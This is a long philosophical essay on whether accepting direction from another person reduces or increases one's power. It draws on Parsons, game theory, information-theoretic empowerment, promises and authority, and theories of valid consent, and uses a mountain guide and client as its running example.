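In 1963 Talcott Parsons argued that the total amount of power can change, by comparing power with bank credit. Suppose a woman deposits 100 in a bank, which keeps 10 in the vault and lends 90 to a man who wants to build a sawmill. She can still write cheques for 100 and he can spend 90, so together they can spend 190, although there is still only 100 in notes. But if she and the other depositors all ask for their money on the same morning, the bank can't pay, because most of it has gone into sawmills. She might get 10 back, and nobody else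 can spend the missing 90 either.

In the political version, citizens deposit obedience by committing themselves to follow laws and support policies, trusting that the government will use the extra power for goals they share. The government can then do things that nobody could have done without those commitments. Parsons's example was the New Deal, when the American government took on a much larger role in the economy. The government still keeps force in reserve, just as a lender needs courts that will make borrowers repay. The political equivalent of a bank run is a collapse of trust. Parsons thought that McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in American public life in the 1950s, had caused such a collapse and reduced the total amount of power instead of moving it from one group to another.

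Parsons could also explain why power sometimes looks fixed. In an economy with no net new investment, one person can get richer only if another gets poorer, and he thought politics is similar when everyone merely carries out routine duties. On this view, the total is fixed only until people take on new commitments.

The comparison fits the climb fairly well. While the climber trusts the guide, he can choose a ridge that two people can cross only if neither stops to argue, and they both get across. If she loses faith in him halfway and questions every step, they may both get stuck. Both have then lost power and nobody has gained any, which contradicts the transfer claim.

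Parsons's comparison of power to money has weak points. The man with the sawmill owes the bank 90, so the loan by itself hasn't made him any richer. It lets him spend now in return for a promise to repay. Read thinks the comparison is insightful but taken too far, and his main objection to Parsons is a different one.

### Whose power grows

Parsons explained how the power of a whole society can grow, but not what this does for the people in it. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's total output but says nothing about the income of a typical household. In Parsons's account, citizens create power for the government and then obey it. It is unclear whether they ever get any of that power back to use themselves.

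So Parsons hadn't refuted Mills. An irresponsible elite could be gaining power while the country as a whole, and most of the people in it, were losing it. A society can also gain power while its ordinary members lose it, and the historian and sociologist Michael Mann thinks this happened when the first states arose, around 3000 BC. Mann used Parsons's idea to describe how places like Egypt and Mesopotamia became able to do things that no earlier society could. But he suspects that ordinary people lost a lot of power, because the new states trapped them in territories and relationships that they could previously have left.

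Directing people can increase what an organization can do while reducing what each person in it can do. A warehouse that tells its workers where to walk every minute of the day may ship twice as many parcels, even if each worker can do less than before. Defending direction by its results therefore doesn't show that the workers kept their power.

The sociologist Anthony Giddens tried to avoid the zero-sum view by saying that power both constrains people and enables them. Read replies that this is true even of a plantation, where the owner's power "enables" the slaves to get certain tasks done. He adds that benefiting entirely through another person's actions doesn't show that someone has much power, since a slaveholder may feed his slaves well. The same caution applies to the climbing example. If the guide had carried the climber over the ridge, she would have crossed it, but it would be strange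 to count this among the things she could do. She walked it herself, which strengthens the case for saying she has power, but how much depends on what she could have got him to do.

Read doesn't think that everyone has to gain before we can say that power has grown, because that requirement would rule out any reform that took power from a dictator. A sensible standard lies somewhere between requiring that only a few people gain and requiring that everyone does, and he admits that he hasn't found it. Refuting the transfer claim doesn't require this standard, because a single counterexample is enough.

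### Acting together and losing elections

Unlike Parsons, with whom she is often grouped, Hannah Arendt thought that power exists when people act together and disappears when they disperse, so only a group can have it. On this view the guide took no power from the climber, because neither had any until they set out together.

Read says that power, in Arendt's account, is either present or absent and does not come in amounts. Her account is therefore poorly suited to working out who gained power and who lost it. Unlike Parsons's account, however, it has a place for individuals. Arendt thought that people show who they are by what they do in public life, and Read would count this capacity as a kind of individual power.

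Arendt's view is hard to use in defence of direction, however, because she claimed that writers who connect power with command and obedience have confused it with violence, which she considered its opposite. Yet people on a rope act together partly because one of them gives orders. Her distinction between power and violence is also hard to maintain. She explained the American defeat in Vietnam by saying that the guerrillas were well organised, and so had power, while the Americans had only the means of violence. But Read notes that the guerrillas also used violence quite effectively.

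The political theorist Mark Haugaard discusses elections, where the parties really are opponents and the winner makes laws that the loser has to obey. The political scientist William Riker thought that analysts should treat democratic politics as purely zero-sum and study how to win, although he accepted that the parties also had common interests. Haugaard argues that losers accept defeat because the rules protect their ability to act in future, which means they may win next time. Without such rules, a group that loses once may stay subordinate for good and therefore has every reason to fight. Both sides are better able to pursue their aims under the rules, so Haugaard concludes that democracy increases the total power in the system.

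Two climbers who take turns leading have a similar arrangement. On Saturday one of them follows a route she argued against, and on Sunday she picks the route. If we looked only at Saturday, we would see one person deciding and the other obeying.

But the losers need a real chance of winning, and Read points out that the right to vote and put up candidates isn't enough to give them one. If the same 40 percent of a town's voters lose every vote for fifty years, it isn't clear that the rules have increased those voters' power much. The same is true of a climber who never gets a turn to lead.

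### A theorem about games with a fixed prize

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, lets us ask more precisely whether the total amount of power is fixed when people's interests are completely opposed. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, c. Chess is an example if the players have one point to share. The players' powers do not add up to a fixed number, even though their payoffs do.

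Let a player's power be the best result that she could expect to get, given what everyone else is doing, averaged over the goals she might turn out to have. In symbols,

power of player i = E[ max over a of u(a, s) ]

where a is an act open to her, s is what the other players are doing, u is the payoff that she can expect from a given s, and E is the average over her possible goals. The theorem is that in a constant-sum game the players' powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that each is already making the best possible reply to the others.

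A player's power, the payoff she could expect from her best reply, is at least as large as the payoff she can expect from her current strategy. These current expected payoffs add up to c, so the players' powers add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if no player could have done better by changing her own strategy.

Suppose Ann and Ben each put down a coin. If the coins match, Ann gets 10, and if they don't, Ben gets 10.

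| Ann | Ben | Ann's power | Ben's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always heads | Tosses the coin | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Tosses the coin | Tosses the coin | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row Ann wins every round, but Ben could take everything from her by switching to tails, so each has the power to get 10. When Ben starts tossing his coin, Ann can no longer count on heads, and the most she can expect is 5. Ben's power stays at 10, because it depends on what Ann is doing and she hasn't changed. Ann has lost 5 in power and Ben has gained none, even though this is a pure contest and his expected winnings have gone up. The total falls to 10 only when both play as well as they can. If someone then changed the rules in Ben's favour and both adjusted perfectly, Ann would lose exactly as much power as Ben gained.

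This measure gives two bad chess players more power between them than two perfect ones. That may seem strange, but either bad player really could win if she found the right moves, because her opponent would not play well enough to stop her. Measuring each player's share of the total instead would remove the oddity, but then our choice of measure would fix the total, as it did with the flasks of tea.

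When a game isn't constant-sum, the total amount of power can vary even if everyone plays perfectly. Suppose two climbers each decide whether to turn up for a climb. If both come, each gets 4. Anyone who stays at home gets 1, and anyone who turns up alone gets 0. Both staying at home is an equilibrium, since neither would gain by going alone, and their powers then add up to 2. Both coming is also an equilibrium, with a total of 8. Moving from the first equilibrium to the second raises each climber's power by 3.

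This measure doesn't capture who is giving the orders. A client scores highly on it if her guide does exactly what she would want, even though he could stop at any time. It does show that conflicting interests are not enough for the transfer claim, which also requires everyone to play perfectly for a fixed prize.

### Tannenbaum's control graph

The social psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum studied the question in factories, trade unions, voluntary associations and other organisations from the 1950s onwards. He asked members how much influence each level of their organisation had over what went on there, usually on a five-point scale from little or none to a very great deal. He then plotted the average answer for each level on a "control graph", with the levels of the hierarchy along the bottom and influence up the side. A line that slopes steeply down from managers to workers shows that control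 is unequal. The average height of the line represents the total amount of control.

Tannenbaum concluded that leaders and members both have more control in some organisations than in others, which would be impossible if the total amount of control were fixed. Suppose the members of one firm rate the influence of managers at 4, supervisors at 3 and workers at 2, while in another firm the ratings are 4.5, 4 and 3.5. Every level has more influence in the second firm, and average control is 4 instead of 3. One explanation is that managers who listen to their workers find it easier to get things done, so the workers' influence over managers adds to the managers' influence over them.

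This is probably the most direct evidence against a fixed total, but it isn't very strong. The questionnaire lets people give everybody a high rating. If Tannenbaum had asked them to divide 100 points between the levels, he would have found the same total everywhere, and that wouldn't have shown that power is fixed either. People in a friendly firm may also rate everyone's influence more highly because they like working there. "What went on" also covers a lot, so the managers' 4.5 might reflect influence over closing a factory and the workers' 3.5 influence over the shift rota.

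People can also be wrong about their own influence. The workers in the second firm might give themselves 3.5 because the managers ask for everyone's views at a meeting every Monday, even though the managers then do what they had already decided to do. To check the workers' rating, we would have to look at what they can actually change, and whether they could have changed it before the meetings started.

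## What the directed person could do before and after agreeing

Tannenbaum's questionnaires did not show what the workers could actually change. To find out, we have to compare what someone can do under direction with what she could do otherwise. In the climbing example, several earlier situations could serve as the comparison, and the climber's brother and her climbing partner have each chosen the one that supports their own view.

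### Counting places

Suppose the area has four places worth visiting, two lakes and two summits. Alone, the climber can reach only the lakes. With a guide who will go wherever she asks, she can reach all four. She picks a summit, and once they are on the rope she can either go on or call a halt, in which case he takes her down. If she gave up the right to call a halt when she made her promise at the hut, she can keep that promise only by following him.

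We can measure the person's options at each stage in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it takes one bit to pick one of two places and two bits to pick one of four. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options.

| Stage | What she can do | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Go to either lake | 2 | 1 |
| At the hut, with a guide who goes where she asks | Go to either lake or either summit | 4 | 2 |
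| On the rope, free to call a halt | Go on or go down | 2 | 1 |
| On the rope, without the right to halt | Follow | 1 | 0 |

The balance claim is that direction leaves a person with less power on the whole. It looks false if we compare the first row with the second, and true if we compare the second with the third. The number is the same in the first and third rows, although she has exchanged a choice of lakes for a choice between a summit and a retreat.

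Some of these comparisons are unfair to the guide, because anyone who makes a choice uses up options. A woman who walks to a lake alone has more options at breakfast than two hours later, when she is deep in a gorge and can only go on or turn back. A fairer comparison is between the guided climber and herself at the same hour on a day without a guide. At eleven in the morning she has one bit either way, provided she can still call a halt. If she can't, she has one bit less for that hour with the guide, even though over the whole day, counted from dawn, the guide gave her four places to choose from instead of two. Both statements are true, and they seem to conflict only when people don't say which period they mean.

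The second row also assumes that the guide goes where she asks. If he alone picks the summit, she has three options at the hut: one lake, the other lake, or wherever he takes her. That is about 1.6 bits, less than two but more than she had alone. An offer she is free to refuse can't reduce her options at the moment he makes it, as long as refusing changes nothing else.

### Empowerment as a number

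This way of counting comes from research on artificial agents. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called "empowerment", which has little to do with the political use of the word. They wanted to give an agent something to pursue even when nobody had set it a goal. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. In symbols,

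empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is a way of mixing the available actions. I is the mutual information, which is how much we could learn about the action by seeing how things turned out. If a friend meets the climber at a lake that only one path leads to, the friend knows which path she took. With four places and a reliable path to each, the formula gives two bits. If she would have ended up in the same place whatever she did, her being there tells the friend nothing. Her empowerment is then zero, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes for any agent whose actions have no effect.

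The formula also handles cases in between. Suppose the climber is choosing between the two lakes in fog, and one time in ten she ends up at the wrong one. She still has two options, but her empowerment falls from 1 bit to

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

A guide who only led her reliably to the lake she had chosen would restore almost half a bit without making any new place reachable. That seems right, because someone who often ends up where she didn't mean to go has less power over where she goes.

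*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximisation as a way to score a situation, not a prediction of what the person will do. The measure therefore fits the view of power as a potentiality.

Klyubin and his colleagues scored sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, but a climber can look at the cloud before deciding on the next step. *Goal Revelation* allows for this by letting a person adjust each action to what has happened so far. It considers a human who shares an environment with a robot, so the human's score depends partly on how the robot behaves. Likewise, the score of a climber roped to a guide depends partly on the guide. If the guide stops whenever she tugs, her score is one bit higher than it would be with a guide who ignored her, even though she has made the same promise in both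 cases.

People seem to notice the difference. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This is some reason to think that the number tracks something people care about, though it doesn't show that bits are the right unit of power.

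### Forty identical cells

A prisoner whose jailer lets him choose among forty identical cells has more than five bits of choice, while the climber at the hut has two. She obviously doesn't have worse options than he does, so this way of counting must be flawed.

It is surprisingly hard to say what. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three innocent-looking assumptions force us to rank sets of options purely by their number:

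1. If each of two people has only one option, they are equally free.
2. Having two options is better than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

We should probably give up the third assumption. If the two summits are fifty metres apart on the same ridge, adding the second matters a lot to someone who can reach only the lakes, but hardly at all to someone who can already reach the first summit. But once we drop the assumption, we need to measure how different two options are, and there are many ways to do that.

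Counting options also leaves out how much each one is worth. We could weight each option by how much the climber wants it, but then a guide who talked her out of caring about the lakes could block the way to them without lowering her score. Counting avoids this problem because the score doesn't depend on what she wants. Weighting options by what she has good reason to want would also avoid it, but people would disagree about what those reasons are.

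Defining empowerment by what the agent's sensors register creates a smaller problem. Someone who mails an anonymous gift and never learns whether it arrived has brought something about, so she had the power-to, but under that definition this power adds nothing to her empowerment.

Counting options before and after the agreement is probably most useful for identifying which ones the directed person gained and lost. People can then argue about those particular options. In the climber's case, they would argue about the two summits she gained and the right to call a halt that she lost, which is more manageable than arguing about her power in general.

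### What the promise did

The promise at the hut changed the climber's duties but not what she was physically able to do. Terms that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913 help describe this change. A person has a *privilege* of doing something if she has no duty not to do it. A *power* is the legal form of normative power, and a person is under a *liability* if someone else has the power to change her legal position.

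Before the promise, the climber had the privilege of turning left on the glacier whatever the guide thought. Afterwards she had a duty to follow his instructions, and he had a claim that she do so. He had also gained a power, and she was under the matching liability, because each time he said "keep right" he gave her a new duty. As is normal with promises, he could release her, but she couldn't release herself unless she had reserved the right to.

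Hohfeld wrote about law, and later philosophers applied similar ideas to morality. Joseph Raz argued that an act exercises a normative power only if it changes people's duties because it is good for them to be able to change their duties by acts of that kind. A careless driver who injures a cyclist also acquires new duties, but hasn't exercised a normative power, because the point of those duties isn't to let drivers take them on at will. Raz thought the ability to bind ourselves was valuable because it lets us form special ties with particular people.

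David Owens explains the value of promises differently. He thinks people have an interest in having authority over what someone else does, separate from their interest in knowing what she will do. Suppose the guide could tell that his client was too frightened to disobey him. He would learn nothing new from her promise, but it would still give him the authority to decide the route.

Someone who can't make binding promises isn't better off for it. The law in many countries lets a twelve-year-old back out of most contracts. This protects her from bad bargains, but it also means few businesses will make a serious bargain with her.

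### The right to be sued

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, makes the same point about corporations. Legal textbooks say that a corporation has the right to sue and the right to be sued. Schelling explains that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. A company would find it hard to borrow money if no court could hold it to its word. The right looks like a burden when a lawsuit arrives, but without it the company couldn't have done the business that led to the lawsuit. Similarly, the climber's promise was a nuisance an hour below the summit, but a sensible guide had agreed to tie himself to her at six that morning because she had made it.

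Schelling also thought that people could gain power over an opponent by binding themselves. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note on the book, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous work on game theory. One of his examples concerns a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer and no more than 16,000 to anybody else. The buyer and seller could agree on any price in between. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than 16,000, and will forfeit 5,000 if he does. Paying 17,000 would now cost him 22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller learns about the bet, she has to accept 16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the lowest price in the range because he made the higher prices worse for himself.

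Not every promise to obey strengthens the person who makes it in this way. The buyer made his bet with somebody else, and it strengthened him against the seller. The climber made her promise to the guide, so it can't strengthen her against him. It might help her against an ambitious friend on the same rope who wants to push on in bad weather, because she can truthfully say that she isn't free to. If she knows she gets reckless near summits, it might also protect her from herself. Some psychiatric patients similarly use directives to ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse when they are ill.

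### Simon's employment contract

Economists have a model of why someone might accept direction even if her only gain is a share of the proceeds. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon 1951) compares a sales contract, in which the two sides settle in advance exactly what the worker will do, with an employment contract, in which the worker lets the employer choose later, within limits.

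Suppose there are two tasks. On any given day one of them will be worth 10 to the employer and the other 2, with an even chance of it being either way round, and nobody knows which until the morning. If they fix the task in advance, it will be worth 6 on average. If the employer chooses in the morning, he gets 10 every time. Letting him choose therefore creates an extra 4, which they can share. Suppose that either task costs the worker 3 in effort:

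| | Task fixed in advance | Employer chooses later |
|---|---|---|
| Average worth of the task | 6 | 10 |
| Wage | 4 | 6 |
| Worker's gain after effort | 1 | 3 |
| Employer's gain after wage | 2 | 4 |

The worker can no longer decide beforehand which task she will do, but she never minded which one she did, and the higher wage lets her do more on Saturday. But the model doesn't guarantee her the higher wage. If the employer can get her to accept a wage of 4, he keeps the whole gain and she gets nothing for giving up the choice.

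A third task would cause more serious trouble if it were worth 11 to the employer on any day and cost the worker 9. With the wage already fixed at 6, the employer would gain 5 instead of 4 by demanding it, while the worker would lose 3 instead of gaining 3. Their combined gain would be only 2, less than if they had fixed the task in advance. This is why Simon's model also deals with the limits it would be rational to place on an employer's authority.

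In *Use and Abuse of Authority* (2012), Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt tested this trade-off with real money. A principal offered an agent either a sales contract or an employment contract, and they learned only afterwards which of two equally likely situations they were in. Given the payoffs, the best fixed task would produce an average joint surplus of 100, while choosing the right task each time would produce 160. But the principal could always make an extra 30 by demanding a task that cost the agent 130, which reduced the average surplus to 80. In 98.2 percent of employment offers, the principals announced that they wouldn't do this.

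When people couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next, principals demanded the costly task in about half of the cases anyway. Agents earned less on average under employment contracts than under sales contracts. They became reluctant to accept employment contracts, whose share settled at around 40 percent. When people kept the same identification number throughout, abuse was much rarer, because an agent could refuse to work for an abusive principal again. More than 80 percent of the contracts were employment contracts, and both sides preferred them. The experiment measured earnings, not power, but it suggests that the terms of an agreement alone don't determine whether the directed person will be better off.

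Forty years after his original paper, Simon (1991) was still asking why most people in a modern economy are employees rather than independent contractors. Flexibility may be part of the answer, though a person who would starve without a job can't be very selective about which kind of contract to accept.

### For pay or for a shared aim

Unlike Simon's worker, who doesn't care what the employer achieves, the climber cares whether they get down safely. The sociologist James Coleman made this difference central to his theory of authority. *Authority* (Coleman, 1981) defines an authority relation as one in which a person has transferred to another the right to control some of her actions. The relation needn't involve payment. For example, a lost traveller who follows a stranger's directions has given the stranger control over which way he walks.

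Coleman calls authority *disjoint* when the subordinate grants it in return for something else, such as a wage, and *conjoint* when she grants it because she expects to benefit from how the other person will use it. His example of conjoint authority is a worker who joins a union and lets its representative bargain for her. The same worker grants disjoint authority to her employer.

We can use the distinction to see where a directed person might gain. The union member gains only if her representative bargains well, so we have to look at what he gets for her. The employee's gain is her wage, not the firm's success. The climber has put herself under the guide's conjoint authority, while a porter who carries the tent for a day's pay is under disjoint authority. If the guide picks a pointless route, he has let the climber down, but the porter may not mind.

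Coleman thought each kind had its own problems. An employer has to spend more on supervision, because his workers have no interest of their own in the result. In a commune, where everyone shares the aim, each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Coleman also noticed that granting authority without payment takes more trust, yet people who do so are less likely to let the other person pass that authority on. Someone may let the person she loves decide a great deal for her without allowing that person to appoint a deputy, whereas a new employee of a large company accepts orders from managers she has never met.

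The two kinds often mix. A nurse works for a salary and also wants the patients to recover, so she could gain power from the pay and lose power from the way the hospital uses her, or the other way round.

Coleman stresses that nobody can hand over her actions as she might hand over a car. The subordinate still controls her own body and decides each time whether to obey, so the relation lasts only until she withdraws what she granted. This corrects the idea that the guide simply took over the climber's power to choose. But having a choice doesn't show that the climber kept all her power. Coleman agrees with the sociologist Georg Simmel that people have a choice even under a despot, and the victim of an armed robber has one too.

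### The price of a decision

A person might gain from being directed in every way that Simon and Coleman describe and still mind that someone else decides. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to measure how much people mind.

Each participant in their experiment had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. A participant could keep this right or let a partner decide instead. He had to state the minimum effort his partner would have to make for him to give it up. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to him. Either way, his earnings were a lottery, with some chance of a larger sum and some chance of a smaller one.

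Later the participants put a cash value on the same lotteries, this time with no decision attached. A participant who cared only about money would have put the same value on the lottery he got by keeping the decision and the one he got by giving it up. On average, participants valued the second about 17 percent more highly, which means that someone whose own decision was worth 100 to him wanted about 117 before he would let his partner decide.

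This is good evidence that people can lose something they care about even in a bargain that earns them money, which supports a modest version of the brother's complaint. But the premium measures how much participants valued keeping the decision, not how much power they lost by giving it up. Part of it may reflect a liking for power over other people, because the participants' decisions also affected their partners' earnings. Participants who gave up the decision also didn't have to carry out their partners' orders. Having to do so could easily make the premium larger, although someone who finds decisions stressful might pay to be rid of them.

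### Teachers and parents

A piano teacher tells a beginner which scales to practise and how to hold his wrists. The child has less freedom during the lesson than he would at home, but ten years later he can play pieces that would have been impossible for him without the lessons. Comparing only what he may do during the lesson with what he could do at home would leave out this gain in power.

In *The Forms of Power* (1990), the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg called power over a person "transformative" when someone uses it to increase that person's own abilities. A parent or teacher, for example, starts out able to do much more than the child. If the child learns enough, the inequality that the power depended on disappears, and so does the need for the power. The guide could do something similar by teaching the climber to read the snow and place her own protection. After five summers, she might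 be able to reach all four places alone. She would have two bits again, as she had at the hut, but they would no longer depend on him.

Wartenberg was responding to feminist writers who wanted a different idea of power, several of whom are described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives. The psychiatrist Jean Baker Miller defined power as the capacity to produce a change, and thought women might want to be powerful in ways that also increase other people's power. Virginia Held used the relationship between a mothering person and a child as her model, in contrast to the power of "a stronger sword or a dominant will". Nancy Hartsock wrote of power as energy and competence instead of dominance, and Sarah Lucia Hoagland of a "power-from-within" that affects people without controlling them.

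Most of these writers present their idea as an alternative to power-over. Wartenberg thinks it describes a kind of power-over that differs from domination because the person using it aims to empower the people under it. He seems to be right about parents at least. A mother who carries a screaming two-year-old away from a busy road is imposing her will on him, even if she wants him to grow up able to cross it by himself. Miller can still be right about what power can be good for, and her definition allows for power-over.

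Chambers (2006), in *Transforming Power*, applies a similar thought to officials, priests, professors and others in authority. He argues that they can use their power over people to empower those people, by bringing them together, asking questions and supporting what they decide to do. He thinks the powerful would also have less stress and better relationships, and would learn more about what is going on, since people tend to hide the truth from those who have power over them. Chambers wants a "pedagogy for the powerful" to teach them this. We should be a little suspicious of this attractive idea, because it is also what a person in authority would most like to hear.

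### Lasting dependence

Nearly everyone who directs other people can claim to be helping them grow, so the director's intentions aren't very good evidence. The directed person's agreement isn't enough to show whether they gained or lost power either. The Stanford entry describes a case, discussed by the philosopher Serene Khader, in which young women in Tanzania chose to undergo clitoridectomy after an empowerment programme taught them about the practice. If power is just the ability to choose, the programme succeeded. Khader thinks the women were empowered in that they used their capacity to choose, but disempowered in that few of their options would have let them flourish without a sacrifice. When a person's circumstances are bad enough, a choice that puts her below others can still gain her something in one part of her life.

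Looking at what the person can do without the director is more informative. Two guides might each take a client up the same summits for five summers. The first gives his client the map in the second year and lets her make small mistakes. The second keeps the map and answers his client's questions with "don't worry about that". On any day with their guides, the two clients can reach the same places. If both guides retire, the first client can still reach the summits, but the second can reach only the lakes.

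The client without the map hasn't lost anything compared with when she started, since she could reach only the lakes then. She has missed a possible gain, but she can fault the guide for that only if she hired him to teach her. Similarly, we don't think surgeons make patients less powerful by operating on them without teaching them surgery. The client has lost power only if she used to find her own way to the lakes and has forgotten how after five years of following someone else. People who study reliance on AI also worry about this kind of loss.

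Someone judging the arrangement can also ask whether the director decides fewer things over time, and what he would lose if he did. A guide who charges by the day loses income when his client learns to manage alone. He may still be an excellent teacher, but she shouldn't rely on his opinion about whether she is ready. She could plan next Saturday's walk by herself and see how well she manages.

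## When agreeing to be directed is valid

Whether a guide ever had a right to direct his client depends on whether her promise to him was valid. She doesn't find that out by planning her own Saturday walk, which shows her only what she can do without him.

Someone who validly agrees to be directed may lose power even if she has no grounds for complaint, though people tend to assume otherwise. Suppose an expert climber hires a guide to please her nervous husband. She knows the mountain better than the guide does, could easily have said no, and promises to follow his instructions until they are back at the hut. The guide takes her up a route she has often climbed alone and turns her round halfway. She can't complain that he wronged her. The arrangement calmed her husband, but she lost some power, because she gave up the decision about when to turn back and the guide added nothing to what she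 could do that day.

Being directed can also increase a person's power when her agreement isn't valid. A guide might falsely tell a beginner that the mountain closes tomorrow so that she hires him today. He has wronged her, but she still reaches a summit she couldn't have reached alone.

An invalid promise gives the guide no normative power. If the beginner discovers the lie halfway up, she can ignore his orders without breaking her word, though doing so on a glacier might be unwise.

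### Four conditions

To agree validly, a person has to know what she is agreeing to. This is harder with direction than with most things, because she can't know in advance which orders she will get. A climber needs a guide largely for that reason. But she can know what kind of orders to expect, what they are for and how risky they might be. Her agreement isn't valid if the guide is secretly testing a new route for a guidebook and needs a second person on the rope, because she agreed only to a safe trip up a mountain.

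A person who agrees to be directed also needs an acceptable alternative to agreeing. The political theorist Carole Pateman doubted that women had one when they married. Oxford University Press' *Key Thinkers* summarises her doubt as the question of whether a person can consent when they have only one choice. In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of a patient who signs the consent form for a risky operation because her family has threatened to cut her off if she doesn't. A surgeon who knows about the threat does wrong by operating, even though he didn't make it.

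But bad alternatives alone don't make consent invalid. In Pettigrew's example, the patient can still validly consent to the operation even though her illness will leave her unable to work if nobody treats it. The difference seems to be that her family made refusal worse to get her signature, whereas nobody gave her the illness for that purpose. An employer who hires a destitute woman falls between these cases, since he didn't make her poor but may offer her less because she is.

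Both sides also have to understand what the agreement lets the director decide. A climbing guide may tell a client to rope up, but not to lend him fifty pounds. Suppose an office trainee's contract mentions "any other duties", and her manager tells her to collect his children from school. She hasn't agreed to this in any useful sense, since she would have signed the same words whatever he had in mind. John Locke thought that limits on a master's power distinguished service from slavery. Ellerman recounts in *Inalienable Rights* that Locke denied anyone could put himself under another's absolute power, but allowed people to sell themselves into a limited service that he called "drudgery".

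Lifelong drudgery is still a grim prospect, so the person also needs a way to withdraw. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that contracts for personal services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. Mill agreed that people should nearly always have some freedom to back out, except perhaps in matters of money. But he thought Humboldt had oversimplified the question, because someone who encourages another person to rely on her has obligations to him that she can't ignore when she changes her mind. The guide tied himself to the climber because of her promise, so she shouldn't untie the rope in the middle of the glacier. A right to leave at the next safe place is probably enough.

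A right to leave that exists only on paper isn't enough to make the agreement valid. If an employer locks a foreign cleaner's passport in his safe, she can't go home, even if her contract lets her leave with a month's notice.

### Promises made from fear

Thomas Hobbes thought an agreement could be valid even if the person had no acceptable alternative. In *Leviathan*, he argues that a defeated man who promises to serve the victor to avoid being killed on the spot is bound by that promise. Hobbes thought the victor's right to the man's service came only from the promise, not from winning the battle. He added that people also set up governments out of fear, though in their case they fear one another, so anyone who thinks fear invalidates a promise will have trouble explaining why they should obey a government.

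Pettigrew's case of the threatened patient suggests an objection, since coerced consent doesn't release other people from their duties. Hobbes's comparison with government doesn't really answer this. People who set up a ruler to protect them from their neighbours are afraid of the neighbours, while the defeated man is afraid of the person he makes his promise to. A climber who hires a passing guide in a storm may be terrified, but her promise is different from one she makes because the guide is threatening to cut the rope.

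A better argument for Hobbes's view is that the defeated man might want his promise to be binding, because the victor would have less reason to spare him if it were void. This is a good reason once he has been defeated. But if such promises were binding, people would also have more reason to use threats to get them. Before any battle, most people might prefer a rule that made these promises void.

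Locke said that a captive who finds slavery worse than death can always resist his master and be killed. Ellerman takes this to mean that the captive keeps consenting as long as he obeys. But if being killed counts as a way to withdraw consent, people can withdraw it from any arrangement.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

In the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws that allowed free Black people to become slaves voluntarily. Louisiana passed its law in 1859, the year in which Mill published *On Liberty* and wrote that most civilised countries would treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. It is hard to believe that many people under the American laws had acceptable alternatives, but Mill's argument is meant to apply even to someone who did. It goes roughly like this:

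1. The reason for leaving people's voluntary choices alone is respect for their liberty.
2. A voluntary choice is also evidence that the person finds what she has chosen desirable, or at least bearable.
3. Someone who sells herself into slavery gives up all later use of her liberty.
4. So the sale defeats the purpose of letting her choose, and the fact that she stays with her master is no evidence that she finds her life bearable.

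The philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew a general principle from this passage, and Sneddon (2001) criticises that principle in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* Dworkin thinks paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good, is justifiable only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for her. He uses the principle to defend laws about seat belts and motorcycle helmets. Someone could also use it to close a mountain to climbers, because a climber who dies has no options left.

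Mill opposed paternalism, so his view of slavery contracts looks inconsistent. In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Overruling someone may leave her with more choices later, but it reduces her autonomy because somebody else has made her decision. Arneson also describes the position of Joel Feinberg, who would let the state stop people from harming themselves only if their choice was substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it was. Robert Nozick accepted that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

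Part of Mill's view survives these objections. A court that won't enforce a slavery contract doesn't stop anyone from serving a master. A woman could obey a master every day for forty years, and the court would do nothing except refuse to send her back if she left. This refusal is less intrusive than a helmet law. But it lowers the price she could get for selling herself, because nobody will pay much for a slave who can leave. If she wanted the money for her daughter's medical treatment, she would have a real grievance.

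Sneddon thinks Dworkin went wrong by treating freedom as the central value. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, which is making autonomous choices, from deep autonomy, which is being a self-governing person. He thinks it can be right to limit someone's choices when they conflict with her self-government. This explains why the climber's promise is much less troubling than a slavery contract. The climber gives up some choices for a day but still governs her own life, and can decide whether to hire a guide again.

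### Pateman and the employment contract

Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* (1988) attacks agreements to obey more broadly. According to Anderson's review of the book, *Women and Contracts*, Pateman's thesis is that contracts legitimize domination under the guise of equality. For example, under the old English common law, a woman who agreed to marry lost her separate legal existence and could then own property and make contracts only in her husband's name.

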